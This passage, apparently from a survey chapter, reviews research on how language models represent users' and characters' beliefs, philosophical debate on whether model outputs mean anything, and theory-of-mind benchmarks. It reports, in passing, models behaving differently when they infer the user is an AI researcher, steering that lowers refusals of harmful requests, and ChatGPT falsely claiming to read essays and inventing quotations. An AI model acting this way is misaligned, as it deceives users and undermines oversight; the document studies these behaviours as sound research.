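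A plain instruction worked nearly as well as steering, raising the figure for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.93, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 0.45. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) suggests that prompts and steering can have similar effects because both change the same inferred belief. Its Bayesian model accurately predicted language models' behaviour from context length and steering strength.

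### How models keep track of what characters believe

People often don't state their purpose in a message, but a storyteller can specify exactly who saw what. This makes it easier to study how a model represents somebody's beliefs than how it represents their intentions. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a jug with oat milk. A colleague then replaces the oat milk with almond milk, which Noor sees in one version of the story but not in the other.

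Probes could decode what was really in the jug from many parts of Mistral-7B, but they could decode what Noor believed only from a small group of components in the middle layers, with an accuracy above 80%. Without steering, the model answered correctly in 33% of the stories in which the character was mistaken. Steering it in a direction that separated the character's belief from the facts raised this to 66%, while random directions made no difference. In stories where the character had seen the change, steering lowered accuracy from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right still rose from 31% to 58%, so the improvement did not come merely from answering more often that people are mistaken.

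*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) investigated how a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, produces such answers. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. According to the paper, the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by the order in which they appear. To answer a question, it finds the label of the right drink, then uses that label to look up the drink's name.

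They tested this by copying activations between two stories. In the first, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In the second, the correct answer was tea, which came first. They copied activations from the end of the second prompt to the same position in the first. If these activations contained the word "tea", the model should have answered "tea". When they came from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", the first drink in the first story. Only activations from after layer 56 made it answer "tea". Evidently, the model identified the answer's position in the story before it retrieved the word.

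This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because few other explanations would predict "beer". But Prakash and colleagues used only simple stories for which the model already gave correct answers, so their results do not explain its mistakes.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked how models avoid confusing beliefs with facts. In a typical text, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. Much the same part of the activations controls the colour in the answer, whether the question is about Anna's belief or the real colour. Directions they found using questions about her belief worked 87% to 95% as well on questions about the real colour. A different part of the activations, at the end of the question, determines whether the answer gives the belief or the reality. When they removed the relevant component there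 from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy about beliefs fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random component had almost no effect.

Their experiment also shows that a probe can be misleading. A probe trained on the activations for a colour word distinguished the believed colour from the real one with perfect accuracy. Yet changing the part of those activations that controlled the answer did not switch the model between belief and reality.

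Some of this ability develops during pretraining. *Mechanist* (2026) followed a small model, Pythia-1B, through training and found that its ability to handle statements of belief developed along with particular attention heads, the components that pass information between words. But the representations are not fully reliable. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues describes another team's research, in which representations of other people's beliefs improved with model size and further training, but irrelevant changes to the prompt still altered them more than they altered representations of the facts.

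Distinguishing Anna's belief from the facts is different from recognising why somebody wrote a message, because her belief is part of what the text describes and the writer's purpose usually is not. These studies therefore support Andreas's claims about the people mentioned in a text more directly than his claims about its author.

### What models infer about their users

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) directly studied what language models represent about the person writing. They gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters real conversations and some artificial prompts, and asked multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether the user was acting in good faith or seemed stressed. They then compressed each model's activations into 128 numbers. A second copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation, had to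 give the same answers from these numbers alone.

Changing the 128 numbers switched Llama-3.1-8B's answer about a chosen trait of the user in 78% of cases, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random push. When Holmov and colleagues made the model infer a more benign intention from the user, it refused the same harmful requests less often. Changing the user's inferred gender had no such effect.

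This is better evidence than a probe alone that a model's guess about its user affects its behaviour. However, the changes were not very precise, and 37% of the answers about other traits also switched. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly manner were also nearly identical. The models may represent only whether a user is generally friendly or hostile, without separately representing what the user intends. The labels came from the models' own answers, so the study cannot show whether their guesses about users were right.

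There is less evidence from the most capable models, because outside researchers cannot normally inspect their activations. Researchers at Anthropic can, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes their method for putting activations into words. One copy of a model turns activations into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

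They applied the method to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had guessed, from misleading clues, that the user was not a native English speaker. In the five conversations they examined, the descriptions mentioned the other language well before the model began writing in it. This led them to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. The case fits Andreas's argument well, because guessing the writer's first language would have helped the model predict those replies.

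Someone's first language is not an intention, though. The descriptions are also sometimes inaccurate. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their conclusions in other ways. In one test, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of the model's plan for a rhyme, and used the difference between the two versions to steer the model. The model changed its rhyme about half the time.

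*User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, reports that several leading models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. For example, they may be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. This shows that such inferences affect behaviour in recent models, but it doesn't show how the models represent those inferences.

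### Are these representations only summaries of the wording?

A model must infer everything about a writer from the text, as must a human reader who has nothing else to go on. The objection that a probe merely picks up a message's style or vocabulary therefore matters only if the representation depends on particular words or a particular tone, and would fail if somebody expressed the same purpose differently.

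Kwon's main answer was to test the probe on new phrasings, but word counts are a weak baseline for comparison. They contain no information about which words have similar meanings, so they could hardly succeed on new phrasings. A classifier that recognised similar sentences might have done much better. When a sender asks for blunt criticism, a model can also identify the purpose from the conventional meaning of the request alone. The birthday present and portfolio examples are better evidence because the sender does not state a preference.

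Kwon checked two other explanations. In the main experiment, only the senders who wanted criticism made a request, so the probe might have detected requests in general. Kwon therefore had the other senders make requests too, such as to celebrate with them and give no notes. The probe still scored between 0.90 and 1.00 at most of the layers tested, but a classifier using only word counts now reached 0.69. The probe might also have detected warmth, since birthday presents are a warmer subject than portfolios. When trained only on warm messages and tested on neutral ones, it scored 0.83 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.63 in Llama-8B, compared with 0.50 for guessing. This suggests that the probe's results in Llama-8B depended partly on warmth.

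Steele and colleagues took similar precautions in their study of beliefs. They varied the order of the clauses and included two colours, so the model could not succeed by repeating the last colour or copying the only one. The component that selected Anna's belief still worked when they replaced "believes" with "reckons" or "is convinced".

Holmov and colleagues' results are more worrying for experiments that use invented messages. They trained probes on messages to which they had added explicit clues about the user. On a scale from 0 to 1, these probes scored 0.99 on similar messages in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the artificial messages. Most of Kwon's messages are closer to the artificial kind. Kwon's probe correctly classified 23 messages written without a template, including one in which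 somebody six months sober wanted to tell someone. But Kwon wrote those messages too, so they are only weak evidence that the probe would work on what people actually send.

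## Do the sentences a language model produces mean anything?

A system can produce meaningful sentences without understanding anyone. A display at a railway station doesn't process any information about what passengers want, but "The 9:40 will leave from platform 2" is true or false, and passengers rely on it. A system can also understand people without producing meaningful sentences, so evidence that models represent a writer's purpose doesn't show that their replies mean anything.

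The question matters for cooperation because partners tell each other what they have found and what they plan or promise to do. Such sentences are useful only if they can be true or false. *On the referential capacity of language models* (Baggio and Murphy, 2024) discusses a chatbot's biography of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. If "Peano" did not refer to anyone in that biography, then strictly speaking none of its statements about him could be false.

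*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this, while the ants have said nothing. The dispute is about whether a language model's output is more like the trail or the text message.

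### An argument that the outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think it is more like the trail. Their argument is short:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and beliefs.
3. Their outputs therefore have no literal meaning.

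On their view, words don't even have their conventional meaning when a chatbot produces them. This goes further than denying that the chatbot means anything by them in Grice's sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with sentences that people can use to say different things. For example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Her sentence is true on the listeners' interpretation, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat her sentence was about, even though none of her listeners recognised it.

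Another example is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" and "her" could each refer to either woman. Most readers will probably take "she" to be Maya, but they may think of Sita if they know that she needs her red glasses to see that far. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall if the speaker is comparing him with other children his age, but false if the speaker means compared with people in general. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the speaker's intention settles what each of these sentences means, so if a model produced one without any intention, its meaning would not be settled.

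They add a more general argument because many sentences are not ambiguous in these ways. Letters and sounds mean nothing in themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Conventions give them meanings, but the speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but in Canadian English it is about footwear. The intentions need not be conscious. It is enough that Sita's words came from a thought about an animal rather than one about sports equipment.

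The examples show at most that the sentences are ambiguous. If nothing determines which kind of bat a sentence is about, the sentence has two possible meanings rather than none. The general argument shows that conventions depend on people's intentions, but these could be the intentions of a whole community over centuries, so it doesn't show that every new use of a word needs its own intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow some exceptions. If Sita overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind the speaker meant, her report takes its meaning from that speaker. They also set aside cases in which a model's use of "tall" depends on the user's prompt. This could be a large exception, since chatbots usually respond to prompts. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old, the parent has already supplied the comparison.

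### Do models lack the necessary intentions?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by pointing to how models work. A model's tokens often do not match meaningful units. The token for "bat" has the same numerical representation whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. Training rewards predicting tokens, so any beliefs the model acquired would be about which tokens go together. The model also chooses its tokens partly at random, and its possible answers may contradict each other. By contrast, when Sita gives someone directions, she may choose between several wordings, but they all express the same belief.

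The point about "bat" is true only of the model's input. Stone and Stojnić explain that the model then gives each occurrence of a word a representation that depends on its context. During training, the representations of "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" move away from those of "racket" near "din" and "banging". A model that writes about bats as flying mammals has therefore probably distinguished them from the bats used in sport.

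The studies that changed models' representations of beliefs also suggest that models track more than which tokens go together. But Baggio and Murphy point out that being able to model someone else's communicative intentions is different from having intentions of one's own.

Stone and Stojnić themselves doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, and for better reasons. Developers train chatbots to produce replies that people rate highly, and this training may favour certain words regardless of what they convey. Suppose a user asks whether the capital of Spain is Madrid or Barcelona, and guesses Barcelona. A chatbot trained to please might reply, "Yes, it's Madrid", because it favours the word "yes" even when correcting the user. Intentions also involve commitment. Someone who has decided to do something normally stops considering conflicting options, and it is unclear whether a system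 that selects highly rated text commits to anything in this way.

### Why meaningless text would be useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that people can learn a lot from a language model's outputs even if the outputs are meaningless, because readers pretend a competent speaker wrote them, as they might if they came across the ants' trail. They call the result "ersatz meaning". For example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. The user takes "bat" to refer to the animal because that makes the reply relevant and likely to teach them something.

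This explains how readers choose an interpretation, but not why that interpretation is so often true. Someone who followed directions that ants had accidentally traced in the sand would soon get lost, but a chatbot's directions often work, largely because people who knew the way wrote some of the text it learned from. Several of the opposing theories use this connection to explain how the chatbot's outputs could have real meaning.

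### Borrowing reference from other people

Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind. Luke, for example, has only heard of Peano from a sentence wrongly stating that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and he repeats the claim in a text message. Gödel proved this, so the message would be true if it were about Gödel. It is false, so it must be about Peano. Luke's word refers to Peano because he learned it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself. Similarly, many people cannot tell elms from beeches, but they still say something false if they call an elm a beech, because they use the word for whatever kind of tree experts use it for.

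A model trained on the sentence that Luke read has encountered the same name with the same history. Bender and Koller argued that a learner cannot discover from form what words refer to, but on the view that a word's history determines its reference, a speaker need not know that history for the word to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language through a screen. If he wrote about Peano, most people would presumably accept that he was referring to Peano, even though the screen was his only contact with the outside world.

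They don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think whether the words refer depends on whether a model belongs to a linguistic community, which may require an intention, even if unreflective, to use words as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam, one of the founders of externalism, required such an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models cannot have even this intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of a man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. When he calls the aardvark, he isn't referring to the emperor, because he did not intend to use the name as others had. But the example only shows that a speaker can break the link with earlier uses by deciding to use a name differently. Someone who doesn't decide this may not need a further intention to preserve the link.

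Baggio and Murphy object that this kind of explanation covers few words. They accept that a name such as "Peano", or a word for a natural kind such as "water", could have the right sort of history. But the history of "democracy" leads back to a concept, not to an object. "Here" depends on where the speaker is, and a model has no location in the relevant sense. "Us" depends on whom the speaker has in mind. They also reject the idea that words refer on their own. They think people use words to refer, and that how they do this depends on people's minds.

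They still want people to be able to check what chatbots write, so they suggest that a chatbot's summary of a physics paper can be about electrons, and therefore right or wrong about them, even though the chatbot does not refer to electrons. This would preserve most of what users need from factual statements. Plans are harder, because people usually state them with words such as "I", "we" and "now". "Now" seems manageable, since every reply is produced at a particular time, but it may be unclear whom a chatbot's "we" includes.

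### Revising theories built around human speakers

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think theories developed for human speakers need revising before they are applied to AI systems. Their 2021 proposal, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, is that a system can refer to whatever was the main causal source of the information it received in training, even if it has no intention to refer. But millions of people are called Muhammad, and the main source of information about the name might be a famous boxer. A chatbot that told another Muhammad his credit score would then be referring to the boxer.

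That is a good objection to a rule that gives a name the same reference every time someone uses it. A better rule might take account of the current conversation, where the name comes from the customer who just typed it.

Cappelen and Dever went much further in 2025, arguing, according to Stone and Stojnić, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires, that can make assertions and give commands. They treat people's everyday judgements about chatbots as strong evidence for this and want philosophers to revise their theories of mind and language to fit. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever do not explain what a communicative intention would be in ChatGPT's case.

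Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, also thinks that theories based on Grice's work rely on assumptions about humans that do not suit language models. Gvoždiak prefers the rational speech act model because it is about optimisation. That model may well describe how a chatbot chooses its words. But the speaker in it starts with a meaning to convey, and whether a chatbot has one is part of the dispute.

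### Libraries and librarians

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked in the title of a 2024 paper whether language models are more like libraries or like librarians. A library contains meaningful sentences but doesn't mean anything by them, whereas a librarian has beliefs and intentions and can say something new.

Lederman and Mahowald compare language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful because the book is, even though the photocopier has no intentions. Unlike a photocopier, a language model also produces new sentences, but they argue that these can also get their meaning from the training text because the model is sensitive to whether text is intelligible.

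Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying is accurate. They also deny that models are sensitive to intelligibility. If a community wrote the same strings of letters as English speakers but meant different things by them, a model trained on its texts would learn the same statistics and produce the same outputs as one trained on English. The outputs therefore cannot depend on what the strings mean.

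A photocopier would also fail this test, because it would make the same marks in either community. Yet each copy would mean whatever the original meant there, so the test doesn't show that a model's outputs have no derived meaning. The stronger objection is that models combine words in new ways instead of copying whole texts, which makes it harder to say which meaning they have preserved.

New names are a particular problem for the comparison with copying. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to give a real historical figure a new name and describe that person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", whose life matched that of the French revolutionary Robespierre. No earlier use of the name could have connected it to him. According to Stone and Stojnić, Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the name could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to, and that such an intention would make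 the model more like a librarian.

Stone and Stojnić disagree. They believe the text would still be about Robespierre if a friend wrote the same description while thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras, and muddling the facts. This is debatable, since one could also say that the friend made false statements about Barras, much as Luke made a false statement about Peano.

### Meaning without a mind behind it

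Stone and Stojnić argue that a chatbot's outputs have their ordinary meanings whether or not it has intentions. They begin with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. It said it would judge them by reading them as an editor would, and called the first "a stunning piece". When she asked whether it was really reading them, it answered, "I am actually reading them—every word." But it had not opened any of the essays, and it went on to quote lines she had never written.

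Most people would call that answer false, which presupposes that it meant something. Criticising a chatbot for flattery or for inventing quotations presupposes the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the answer is false only on its most natural interpretation, which is how they describe chatbots' factual errors. So the example doesn't refute them, but on their view Guinzburg was mistaken if she thought the words themselves were false, and not just her reading of them.

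Slips of the tongue are better evidence against their first premise. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats". The answer is false and earns no points, even though the contestant did not intend to say "rats". In Stone and Stojnić's explanation, the idea of a cat activates several related words in memory, and the speaker usually says the most active one, even if it is the wrong one. That word then has its conventional meaning, whatever the speaker intended.

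They argue that language models also acquire words from people's use of them and select among those words when producing text, while the ants do neither. A model only has to produce text that accords with the conventions of a language, not take part in them as people do. In the same way, a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

This theory also gives the expected result for Sita, because she selected the word for the animal. Both theories therefore fit her case, but the quiz answer supports Stone and Stojnić. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might still reply that the contestant at least intended to speak English, which they would not say of a model.

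Pronouns are harder to explain without intentions. Stone and Stojnić hold that linguistic rules settle what a pronoun refers to, once it is clear how the parts of a text are connected. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and to Stanley if the sentence compares two things that happened to Stanley.

Their best evidence is the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The speaker obviously means Thatcher. Yet people find the sentence odd and take "her" to be a mistaken reference to Reagan, apparently because the comparison links "her" to the object of the first clause. If people were only trying to work out whom the speaker had in mind, they should settle on Thatcher without difficulty.

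The red glasses remain a problem if nothing in the surrounding text shows how the two sentences are connected. Stone and Stojnić would then need evidence from the model's internal processing that it had selected one structure over another. They also acknowledge that some related proposals need more support, including one about how conversations set the standards for vague words, which could matter for "quite tall". But these difficulties affect particular expressions, and are little reason to think that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means nothing when a chatbot produces it.

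### When a model writes "I will"

Suppose a chatbot writes, "I will send you the report by noon." The theories differ on what the sentence means and whether the chatbot has promised anything.

| Theory | Does the sentence mean anything? | Has the chatbot made a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning requires the producer's own intentions | Only in the reader's pretence | No |
| Words inherit reference from a community | Probably, if the model belongs to the community | Left open |
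| Text can be about things without referring to them | It can be about the report, but "I" is a problem | No, because models cannot form the intention |
| Chatbots are full agents | Yes | Presumably they can |
| Outputs derive meaning from the training text | Yes | Derived meaning alone would not show this |
| Convention and the selection of words are enough | Yes | The meaning of the sentence does not settle this |

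When a person seriously says "I will send the report by noon", they normally assert that they will send it and commit themselves to doing so. Stone and Stojnić separate these acts from the meaning of the words. If a chatbot produces the same sentence and no report arrives by noon, the sentence was false, but it doesn't follow that the chatbot asserted or promised anything. Similarly, if a station display shows the 9:40 leaving from platform 2 and it doesn't, passengers blame the railway company, not the display.

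The company can answer for the display because it set up the system to pass on particular information. Stone and Stojnić note that people at a bank can likewise communicate through form letters, but that nobody designs the content of a chatbot's individual replies. A company could still agree to accept responsibility for whatever its chatbot tells customers, and the commitment would then be the company's, even if the chatbot's sentence began with "I".

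In *Dynamic Derived Intentionality in Large Language Models*, Tortoreto (2026) argues that language models are not answerable for what they produce. On this account, they operate through "a meaning they do not own", and training on human feedback adjusts them to norms that exist outside them. Tortoreto attributes this to how current systems are built and allows that a very different kind of system could be answerable.

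A user could still reasonably rely on the chatbot's sentence if reports had nearly always arrived after similar sentences, just as travellers rely on a timetable. But that record might be a poor guide if, for example, the chatbot received a more urgent task at eleven. A person who had promised the report would still have a reason to send it.

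## How well do language models infer intentions, and do they use what they infer?

A chatbot's promise to send a report by noon is of little use if the chatbot has misunderstood which report the user wants. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well language models infer what people believe, want and mean, and whether the models act on what they infer. The scores go out of date quickly. Several studies from the second half of 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both companies have since released stronger models.

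### Passing and failing false-belief stories

The dispute began with the false-belief stories that psychologists use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 such stories to several models. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first version of GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, about as many as six-year-olds do.

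The psychologist Tomer Ullman doubted that the models were reasoning about beliefs. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), he made small changes to two stories that GPT-3.5 had passed. In the second, which resembles the story of Sally's marble, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box.

| Change to the story | What the character should think | GPT-3.5's answer and its probability |
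|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | The bag holds popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | The label tells her nothing | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | The bag holds popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | The bag holds popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The box is transparent, and a glass chest replaces the basket | The cat is in the box | The chest, 94% |
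| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | The cat is in the box | The basket, 99% |

When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 usually completed a sentence about what Sam loves eating with "popcorn", but an extra space earlier in the story changed the completion to "chocolate".

Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a program gets 100 easy multiplications right but cannot do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, and its average score is misleading.

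Kosinski had argued that either the models have theory of mind or the tests do not measure it. Ullman replied that a test can be valid for people and still be poor evidence about a machine. A correct answer is evidence of theory of mind to the extent that the test-taker is likely to have reached it by reasoning about minds, and we have other reasons to think that people reason this way.

In a revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), Kosinski made the test much stricter. Each of the 40 tasks now had eight versions: the false-belief story, three stories in which the character's belief is true, and the same four with the two objects or places swapped. Each version had two questions, and a model had to answer all 16 correctly to solve the task. Random guessing between two words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 (March 2023) solved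 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 (June 2023) solved 75%.

In one of the new versions, a cousin phones Sam to tell her that the bag contains popcorn. GPT-4 answered correctly 99.6% of the time, although GPT-3.5 had nearly always been wrong about Ullman's very similar story.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's open model Llama 2 70B with people. On ordinary false-belief stories, including newly written ones, the people and all three models got nearly everything right. The GPT models again did badly on Ullman's variations, but the 757 people who took them got half of them wrong. This weakens Ullman's argument, because he had assumed that the changes would not matter to anyone with theory of mind.

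### What a pass or a failure shows

GPT-3.5's mistake about Mark suggests how it might have passed the original story. Versions of the Sally story are common in books and on the internet, and the right answer is usually where the object used to be. A model could learn to give that answer without considering what anyone had seen.

Memorised wording cannot fully explain the scores. A research assistant who did not know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models' training data came from before September 2021. But a new story can follow a familiar pattern. The true-belief versions are a better safeguard, because a model that always expected the character to be wrong would have solved no tasks. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, which is fairly good evidence that it used the details of who knew what.

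That does not show how it used them. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a published reply to Kosinski by psychologists and a computer scientist, recommends ruling out simpler explanations one by one, as researchers have done with animals. It suggests starting with associative learning.

A model's failure can also have more than one explanation. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time to find out where models went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model could lack this common sense about containers and still reason well about beliefs. That gap would not explain the mistake about Mark, who had moved the cat himself.

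Studies of many models show gradual improvement with some persistent quirks. Steele and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 41 open models by Trott and colleagues, in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character knew. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed two families of models through training. Their accuracy on false-belief stories rose, but verbs that leave open whether a belief is true, such as "thinks", biased their answers. A person could answer without that clue by keeping track of who had seen what.

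### Making an inference and using it

Strachan and colleagues also tested understanding of hints, irony and social blunders. About 50 people took each test, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and understanding hints, such as a remark about the heat from someone who wants a window opened.

GPT-4 did worse on stories about social blunders. In one, Lisa visits her friend Jill and calls the curtains horrible, just after Jill has bought them. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, it usually replied that it could not tell from the story. When they asked instead whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not, GPT-4 answered every question of this kind correctly. It had apparently made the inference but avoided stating it as fact.

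Llama 2 70B beat people on the original version, with a perfect score in all but one chat. However, the right answer was always that the speaker had not known, and further tests suggested that the model simply tended to give that answer.

A model can also state a correct inference and then fail to use it. Matthew Riemer and colleagues, in a 2024 paper arguing that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models, distinguished literal from functional theory of mind. Literal theory of mind is the ability to say what others think or predict what they will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose one's own actions accordingly. Someone who correctly predicts that an opponent will play rock, and then plays scissors, has only the literal kind. Van Duijn and colleagues call the difference the literal–functional gap.

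*SimpleToM*, a 2024 benchmark by Yuling Gu and colleagues, showed a related gap between inferring a mental state when asked and applying it unprompted. For example, a model might correctly say that Sam thinks the bag contains chocolate but predict that Sam, who wants popcorn, will buy the bag. Kwon found that some models represented a sender's wish for recognition but often offered feedback anyway, which may be another case of this gap. A helper needs to act on what it infers, and questions about stories do not measure that ability.

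### Do answers follow the purpose or the wording?

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, propose a test that looks only at how a model's answers vary. If two requests have the same purpose, a model that understands them should answer both in the same way, however people word them. If the purposes differ, so should the answers. They divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to 1:

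- intent sensitivity, which comes from differences in purpose;
- articulation sensitivity, which comes from different wordings of the same purpose;
- model uncertainty, which comes from differences between repeated answers to exactly the same request.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose people ask a chatbot how much to spend on a hotel room. Half want the cheapest safe room, half want somewhere special, and each group words the question in two ways.

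| What they want | Average answer to the first wording | Average answer to the second wording | Average for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap room | $80 | $120 | $100 |
| Somewhere special | $180 | $220 | $200 |

The average answer for each purpose is $50 from the overall average of $150, and the average for each wording is $20 from the average for its purpose. If repeated answers to the same request have a standard deviation of $15, the total variance is 50² + 20² + 15², or 3,125. Purpose accounts for 80% of the variance, wording for 13% and chance for 7%.

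Kunievsky and Evans tested five models from the Llama and Gemma families on requests about health, logistics, finance, travel and social planning. They varied the wording of each request by translating it through a series of very different languages and back into English. Within each family, purpose usually explained a larger share of the variation in the larger models' responses, but the gains were uneven and often modest. Larger models were also more sensitive to wording. The shares due to purpose and wording can both rise if the share due to chance falls.

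As Kunievsky and Evans make clear, the test measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If the chatbot recommended $200 rooms to people who wanted a cheap one and $100 rooms to the others, the three shares would not change. Translation also produces fairly small variations in wording. In one of their examples, a traveller who wants the quickest way to Terminal B might ask how to get to the gate for flight 718, a rewording that translation would not produce. Wording should also sometimes affect the response. A model that treated "Are you able to close the door?" and "Could you close the door?" alike would be ignoring evidence about what the speaker wants.

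### Taking back a hint

A speaker can cancel an implicature, so a listener has to be ready to revise their inference. In an example from *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026), Bo offers to help and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. Bo will infer that Cai needs him to buy them. If Aya adds that Cai must have got around to it by now, Bo should become less sure.

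Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected 271 examples, which linguists checked and 90 other people rated. They asked each model whether the implied belief was true, with and without the cancelling remark. A model counted as recognising the implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the remark lowered the probability of "true". The table gives results for invented exchanges like Aya's and for excerpts from real telephone conversations, and the best model differs from row to row.

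| | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the implicature, invented exchanges | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 with reasoning) |
| Recognised the implicature, real conversations | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Recognised the cancellation, real conversations | 92% | 84% (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |
| Recognised both, invented exchanges | 90% | 76% (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |
| Recognised both, real conversations | 72% | 40% (Qwen 3 32B with reasoning) |

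The main difficulty in real conversations was noticing that there was an implicature at all, since these can be subtle. For example, one speaker says that they live close to the golf course, implying that they play there, and later mentions that the house is taking up their time.

The models did much better when "some" implied "not all", but this doesn't show that they understood the speaker. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all of these cases right even when the researchers hid what the speaker had said and showed only the implied belief. They may have treated statements beginning "Not all" as usually true.

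The comparison with people is less fair than it appears in the table. People rated how likely each belief was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted an implicature as recognised if the rating was above those people's own average. Half of the examples they rated included a remark that cancelled the implicature, which lowered that average. The models had to meet a stricter standard, favouring "true" outright.

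Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also conclude that models are better at keeping beliefs than at changing them. In the real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its answer after an irrelevant remark 96% of the time, but responded correctly to a cancelling remark only 32% of the time. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because a model that answered "false" to everything would get 100% for keeping its answers and 0% for changing them. GPT-5.4 was also worse than chance at recognising these implicatures, so it often hadn't made the inference that the remark was supposed to cancel.

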